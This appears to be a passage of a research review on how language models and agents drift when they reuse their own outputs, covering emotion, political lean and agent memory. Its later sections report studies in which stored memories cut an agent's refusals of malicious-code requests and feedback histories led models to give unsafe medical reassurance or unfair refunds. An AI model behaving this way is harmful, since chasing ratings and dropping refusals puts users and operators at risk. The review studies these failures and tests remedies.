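Counting words associated with a value would be no more reliable than scoring rudeness. One of Mistral-7B's Continue chains was about making xiangqi, or Chinese chess, accessible to disabled players. In a single step, the number of hashtags rose from 12 to 283, most of them variations on "inclusive" and "accessible". By step 45, the text was a list of slogans about inclusive design, and the practical suggestions for players had disappeared.

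### Certainty and moral disgust

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 steps with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated each chain 100 times. They asked the model to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent. This instruction encourages summarising, which may explain some of the losses. In one experiment, a news article shrank from 195 words to about 50.

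One experiment started with ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hedged to absolutely certain. On a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, the five more assertive versions initially scored 3.06 points higher on average than the other five. After 100 steps the gap was 0.25, about 8% of its original size. All ten versions had moved toward the middle and ended up near 4.4.

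Another experiment comes closer to moral judgement. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each with a different emotion. The post expressing disgust used moral condemnation and the language of contamination, while the angry one spoke of betrayal and a desire for retribution. A language model then judged which of the five emotions best described each text. After step 100, one extra step asked Gemini to share the text with a human reader. These are the percentages of texts that kept their original emotion:

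| Original emotion | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After the step for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100 | 96 | 27 |
| Anger | 99 | 94 | 59 |
| Joy | 100 | 89 | 92 |
| Hope | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| Disgust | 16 | 4 | 1 |

Disgust had mostly disappeared within ten steps, and by the end the judge classified 61% of those texts as hopeful. The judge had to choose one of five emotions, so a neutral announcement of a new job could easily count as hope. Separate intensity ratings confirm that disgust faded, from 5.0 to 1.6 out of 5, but hope reached only about 3.

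Anger survived, so the model wasn't simply removing everything negative. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that basic emotions survive better than emotions involving moral evaluation or thoughts about the future. That is possible, but they tested only one post per emotion. Running the same post 100 times shows how much the chains vary by chance, but it doesn't show whether other disgusted posts would give similar results.

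The step written for a human reader changed the anger and anxiety in the text far more than the previous 100 steps had. Most samples in an instruction dataset are also answers to people, so this step may indicate how tone would change in a pipeline better than the rest of the chain does. If so, the intended audience could affect tone as much as the number of rounds does.

The same paper has conflicting results about positive feelings, and there is evidently no general rule that repeated transmission makes text more cheerful. The joyful post in the table above fell only from 7.0 to 6.8 on a seven-point positivity scale, but in a separate experiment on emotional intensity, the most excited version of a similar career announcement fell from 6.1 to 3.9. The model and instruction were the same, so the difference probably comes from the wording of the individual posts. Perez and colleagues also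 cite 2023 chains by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which a model, like people, tended to favour negative information over positive.

### Political arguments and political lean

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested political content with two disputes, one about allowing apartment buildings in single-family neighborhoods and the other about a university hosting a controversial speaker. Each text contained a strong and a weak argument for each side. The researchers defined eight key ideas for each argument and counted how many remained after 100 steps.

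On average, 19% of the ideas survived for arguments in favour and 20% for arguments against. Strength mattered more, with 25% surviving for strong arguments and 14% for weak ones. This advantage largely disappeared when each argument was passed on alone. In the environmental case for apartments, one of the weak arguments, 34% of the ideas survived when it was passed on alone but only 14% when it was passed on with the other three.

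A dataset can lose some views without leaning to the left or right. For example, an unusual moral consideration raised in a seed might be replaced by more familiar ones. Another of their experiments started with a text that set out three perspectives on data privacy. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three survived on average, and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off had fallen from 100% to 59%. Advocacy rose only slightly, from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 5, so the texts had lost much of their balance without clearly taking a side.

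*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* did find shifts in political lean, but in a test of retraining. Small models trained on tweets by US senators and generated new ones over 20 generations, using the mixed pool described earlier. The test used five starting mixes of left-wing and right-wing tweets. The lean weakened when the human data was extremely left-wing or right-wing, grew when it was moderately left-wing, and reversed when it was moderately right-wing.

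These look like three different effects, but a single attractor slightly to the left of neutral could produce all of them. Suppose −1 is far left, 1 is far right, the attractor is at −0.3, and half of each initial distance from it survives:

| Starting lean | Final lean | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.65 | weaker |
| −0.1 | −0.20 | stronger |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | reversed |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | weaker |

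On this reading, the growth in the second row comes from the models' own lean, which happens to be in the same direction as that of the human data. Anyone who tested only moderately left-wing tweets might wrongly conclude that the loop amplifies whatever lean it starts with.

The two political results don't necessarily contradict each other. Ghafouri and Ferrara counted surviving arguments in two disputes, while the retraining experiment used very different models and rated the lean of whole tweets. Neither study directly measured a moral judgement, such as whether breaking a promise is wrong. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* lists earlier chain studies on text drift, cooperation, invented languages and training on generated data, but none on moral judgement. Chain studies that track cultural values, such as respect for elders, are also hard to find.

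### Chains that stop changing

The regression method assumes that later steps have the same effect as earlier ones. To check this, Perez and colleagues predicted the attractors from the first ten steps and compared the predictions by eye with the texts at step 50. The predictions looked reasonable, but other chains changed quickly and then almost stopped.

The experiment on emotional intensity shows how the method can then fail. Ghafouri and Ferrara started with five announcements, rated from 2.3 to 6.8 on a scale of 1 to 7. A line fitted to their published averages has a slope of 0.46 and puts the attractor at 0.5, below the bottom of the scale, although the average intensity had levelled off at around 2. The announcement that started as the second most intense also ended up below the one that started as the second least intense, so no straight line could describe the results well.

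*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which texts paraphrased 15 times settled into repeating cycles. Switching between prompts or models disrupted the cycles only slightly. Once a chain repeats itself, further steps remove nothing more, so the formula λ^t for reusing only the last round's samples would overestimate the loss.

### From one text to an example pool

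All the prompt-based chains here are an extreme form of last-round-only reuse, because each prompt contains one text instead of eight and never includes the original. The task also differs, since the model is asked to relay or continue that text rather than write a ninth example after reading eight.

The effect of keeping the human seed would be easy to test, because Perez and colleagues published their code. Anyone could rerun the Take inspiration chains with the human text in every prompt next to the latest output. If the two texts had equal weight and λ were 0.8, the earlier formula for a quota predicts that about two-thirds of the initial differences would remain after 50 steps, compared with almost none without the human text.

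## Agents that reuse their own past answers as examples

An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, for example by running commands and reading the results. Many agents save a record of each finished task and retrieve similar records as examples for new tasks. These records form an example pool from which agents reuse whole responses, whereas Self-Instruct reused only instructions. If an agent once wrote a flattering letter about a friend's failing café, it can retrieve that letter as an example when someone asks for one about a failing bakery.

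Agents usually choose examples by similarity, a different reuse rule from the five main ones. A program compares the new task with every stored one and puts the closest matches in the prompt. For common kinds of task, generated records can displace the seeds even faster than under uniform draws, because some generated records will nearly always match the new task more closely than the seeds do. A seed for a rare kind of task can keep appearing for much longer. Choosing by similarity also fills the prompt with records of almost the same task, so if the agent made the same mistake in all of them, nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

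### Storing successful runs

The case for reuse is that it makes agents better at their tasks. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They used three benchmarks: household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), database queries (InterCode-SQL) and a game of combining elements into new ones (Wordcraft). The agent started with a store of 18, 10 and 4 human-written examples, respectively. It then attempted 800 to 4,000 training tasks per benchmark and added each successful run to the store. At each step of a new task, it retrieved the six or ten most similar runs as prompt examples.

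These are the success rates on separate test tasks, averaged over five trials, with published spreads of one to three points:

| Examples in the store | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Human examples and all successful runs | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Selection among whole stores | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| Selection among individual runs | 90% | 81% | 72% |
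| Both kinds of selection | 93% | 82% | 69% |

Most of the gain on ALFWorld came from just storing successful runs. The stronger GPT-4o scored 88% with only the human examples, about the same as GPT-4o-mini with its own successful runs. Even the second row involves a filter, because the environment checked every run and the agent discarded its failures.

Trials of the same procedure ended with noticeably different success rates, because an early run can influence many later ones. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore built five stores of examples in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best.

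They also found that some successful runs led to failures when the agent used them as examples. A run can succeed despite a bad decision, and a later run that copies the decision may not be so lucky. To select individual runs, they scored each one by how often the tasks that retrieved it succeeded:

score = Σ (outcome × retrievals) / Σ retrievals

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A run that the agent retrieved four times during a successful task and once during a failed one scores 4/5, or 0.8. The final store keeps the best-scoring run for each training task. As printed, the procedure starts with this store empty and reserves no places for human examples, so having human examples in the prompt may have contributed little to the 72% on Wordcraft.

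Starting with human examples still helped. In another Wordcraft test, an agent that began with an empty store improved as it collected successes, but after 4,000 training tasks it had not caught up with one that began with a few human examples. By then, the second agent's store would have held more than 2,000 successful runs, so human examples made up only about 0.2% of it. Their lasting effect must have come largely through the runs the agent modelled on them, as in the earlier calculation of second-hand influence.

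This is one of the few direct comparisons of the same growing pool with and without its seeds, but it covers one game and measures only success. The unseeded agent may have fallen behind because it solved fewer hard tasks early on and so had fewer good examples of them. That would tell us little about whether a seed's tone or stance lasts.

### How closely agents follow their records

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong, Lin and colleagues measured what happens when the stored runs contain errors. They tested three agents that mostly used GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each agent began with 100 to 180 records, but not all of these came from people, since GPT-4o wrote the network agent's starting records.

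The researchers compared four rules for adding new records. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed successfully:

| What enters the store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

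Agents that stored every past answer did worse than agents that kept only their original examples, by eight points in the driving task. Storing only the answers that a language model approved greatly improved the health-records agent, but the driving agent still did worse than with its original examples alone. Xiong and colleagues call their strictest rule for storing answers human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing each answer with the correct one.

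Their explanation is that agents follow experience, meaning that the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the new output resembles the stored output. The two similarities are strongly correlated, but this doesn't prove copying. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so an agent that ignored its records could show some of the same correlation.

A second test, in the driving task, is more convincing. The researchers kept the same retrieved situations but replaced the agent's own stored paths with correct ones. Performance rose immediately, so the content of the records was influencing the output. When the store accepted every run, or every run that a language model approved, the gap between performance with the agent's own paths and with the correct ones grew over time. Under the strictest rule for accepting runs, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent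 did slightly better with its own paths.

The driving agent retrieved only one record per task, so every stored path had a single parent. The store therefore formed branching transmission chains, in which an error in one path could pass to all its descendants. Errors in the starting records were just as harmful. When the researchers added random noise to those records and then stored nothing new, performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

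If agents follow a record's stance as closely as its path or code, one flattering letter could lead to many more. Xiong and colleagues tested accuracy, so their results make this plausible but don't confirm it.

### Five human demonstrations and a growing pool

*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, October 2026) kept human and generated examples in separate pools. In the study, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, controlled a robot arm directly. The human pool held five demonstrations of each of four tasks: operating a claw machine, stacking cups, folding a cloth and closing a lid. After each success, the model added useful segments of its own run to the second pool and could adapt them in later attempts.

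Time and cost fell sharply after the first one or two successes. For closing a lid, both fell by more than half between the first and second successes. For stacking cups, the cost of using the model fell from about $18 to $7 between the second and third successes. Later runs varied but generally stayed cheaper and faster.

These figures cover ten successful runs per task and leave out the time and cost of failed attempts, so they don't show the total time and cost of obtaining a success. The reused segments may not explain all of the improvement, because the model also kept its context between runs and was instructed to update its strategy to improve reliability, time and cost. The researchers describe the trend as observational and don't claim that the accumulating examples caused it.

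The experiment did not test how much the human demonstrations influenced later runs, because the same five were available throughout. The published figures are consistent with the model relying on them every time or ignoring them after its first success. In a separate experiment, adding short demonstrations of how to correct mistakes raised Astra's success at closing a lid from two attempts in ten to five in ten. This suggests that extra demonstrations help, but those attempts were independent, so the demonstrations did not have to compete with a growing pool of the model's own examples.

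A marked-seed test could measure the human demonstrations' influence, for example by comparing one set showing the lid gripped at its edge with another showing it gripped at its center. The test could also check how carefully the robot handles objects, which time and cost don't measure.

### Refusals after memory accumulates

The most direct evidence about values comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They ran an agent called SE-Agent, built on the large coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B, on 50 software problems for three rounds. The agent distilled strategies from its runs and kept them in memory. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, first without memory and later with the strategies in its prompt. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

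| Prompt | Refusals | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 159 (99.4%) | 1 (0.6%) |
| Stored strategies | 87 (54.4%) | 33 (20.6%) |
| Stored strategies and a caution about using them | 107 (66.9%) | 21 (13.1%) |

Refusals fell by 45 percentage points. The rise in successful attacks was smaller, because in 40 cases the model neither refused nor produced code that counted as a success. The test compares only the start and the end, so it doesn't show whether the loss grew with each round or was already there after the first.

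The memory contained strategies drawn from the runs, not the runs themselves, so this is also not a pure case of reusing examples. But the generator's weights stayed the same throughout, so the drop must have come from the changed prompt.

I think it's more likely that the memory only gave the agent a pattern of compliance to follow than that it changed the agent's standards.

The strategies came from ordinary software problems, where the right response is presumably always to write code. A prompt full of such advice is evidence that requests in this setting get code, which counteracts the model's tendency to refuse even if none of the advice suggests that malware is acceptable. The caution in the last row was that the memories were only for reference and the model had to decide independently. As quoted, it doesn't mention harm, yet it restored 20 of the 72 lost refusals, so the model could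 evidently still recognise that it should refuse some of these requests.

Neither point is conclusive. The caution may have made the model warier in general, and the study did not test unrelated text of the same length, which might also have reduced refusals. A better test would be to load the memory and ask the model whether each of the 160 requests is harmful, without asking it to fulfil them. If it still called nearly all of them harmful, the memory would have changed its behaviour but not its standards. Researchers could then add a few records of justified refusals to the memory and see whether the model went back to refusing.

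### What selection by success rewards

SE-Agent's memory was unrelated to the harmful requests. In other cases, the memory itself encourages the wrong behaviour, because agents usually keep the answers that succeeded by whatever measure the feedback uses.

Suppose an agent writes letters to people with failing business plans and stores the ones that get a high rating from the recipient. Its seeds are candid, and so are 80% of its first letters. The other 20% offer false reassurance, which comes from the generator's prior. Recipients give high ratings to 90% of the reassuring letters but only 50% of the candid ones. If each new round copies the mix of letters stored in the round before, then

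odds of candour next round = current odds × 50/90

| Round | Candid letters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 6 | 17% |
| 11 | 1% |

The ratings amplify a tendency from the generator's prior that the seeds would have reduced. If recipients rated both kinds equally, the share would stay at 80%. A real agent would probably change more slowly, because it keeps older records and doesn't copy them perfectly, but it would change in the same direction as long as recipients rated reassurance higher.

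Shao and colleagues tested whether models follow such incentives when they appear in memory. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the history led Gemini 2.5 Pro to offer someone who had been shot only reassurance and deep breathing. The seven models' average rate of unsafe responses was 71.8% with the histories and zero without them. Even strong models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 often took the action that had earned good feedback, at the expense of the people involved.

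The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the result doesn't measure how often an agent would build up such a memory by itself. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B, in which the agent created its own history. It behaved safely until about round 60 and then suddenly got worse. The logs show that shortly before this, it had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The test used only ten queries at each checkpoint, but it suggests that a single well-rated record can have a large effect, and an average carry-over would not predict such a sudden decline.

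These examples differ from the SE-Agent test because a stored rating is evidence about what someone wants, so the agent could reasonably infer that good service here means giving refunds. That inference is closer to a change of standards than copying a coding habit is, but it also depends on the memory being in the prompt.

Sarukkai and colleagues' score for individual runs would not solve this problem. It removes runs whose bad decisions lead to later failures, but a customer's rating doesn't show whether a refund was fair to the company. A refund that keeps earning high ratings counts as a success every time, so its score would approach 1. This matters less in ALFWorld, because the environment checks whether the agent has done what the instruction asked.

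### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent on how to treat its memories. The cautionary instruction that restored some of SE-Agent's refusals also reduced unsafe responses in the handwritten cases from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. It adds almost no overhead, but on its own it doesn't prevent most of the unsafe responses.

Another approach is to delete records that the agent has retrieved several times with poor average results. When Xiong and colleagues did this, scoring the results against the correct answers, the success rate rose from 38.9% to 42.7% for health records, from 50.9% to 51.8% for driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks. When a language model scored the results instead, deletion barely changed the success rate for health records and lowered it for the other two tasks, including a fall from 60.7% to 53.1% for network attacks.

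Pruning can also remove the seeds. In one version, which also deleted rarely used records, the network agent's store started with 100 records and shrank to 82, so at least 18 of the originals must have been deleted. This rule would give human examples no special protection, and a candid seed that earned poor ratings would be among the first removed.

Deleting a bad record leaves behind the runs it influenced. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent can follow a faulty rule, store the resulting run, and later infer the same rule from that run even if someone has deleted the original. They found associations between earlier and later faulty rules that fit this account but can't prove it.

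Their remedy is to store only runs and outcomes. When a new task arrives, the agent may write fresh guidance from these records, but it discards the guidance afterwards. The researchers tested this on three benchmarks with three models. Averaged over the nine published results, the success rates were:

| What the agent stores | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Runs | 53.5% |
| Rules inferred from runs | 49.0% |
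| Both | 49.3% |
| Runs, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Storing past runs worked better than storing rules in seven of the nine comparisons. The advantage of the last method is harder to interpret, because it also learns from past outcomes whether to write guidance and which kind. It might have helped SE-Agent, whose memory consisted of lasting strategies, but these benchmarks measure task success, not refusals. A run that contains an unfair refund would also stay in the store, and the agent could draw the same bad lesson from it again.

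Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change to an agent's memory and saving versions that people have checked, so that an operator can restore one. Restoring a version from before a bad record was added would remove that record and any later records derived from it. They did not test this approach, and it depends on someone noticing the problem and knowing roughly when it began.

Keeping human examples in every prompt is the remedy closest to Self-Instruct's quota, but these studies did not test how it affects an agent's behavior. Researchers could start with SE-Agent by writing a few records in which the agent declines a harmful request and explains why, placing them next to the stored strategies, and repeating the 160 requests. Running the test after each round of memory would show whether the records keep working as the strategies accumulate.
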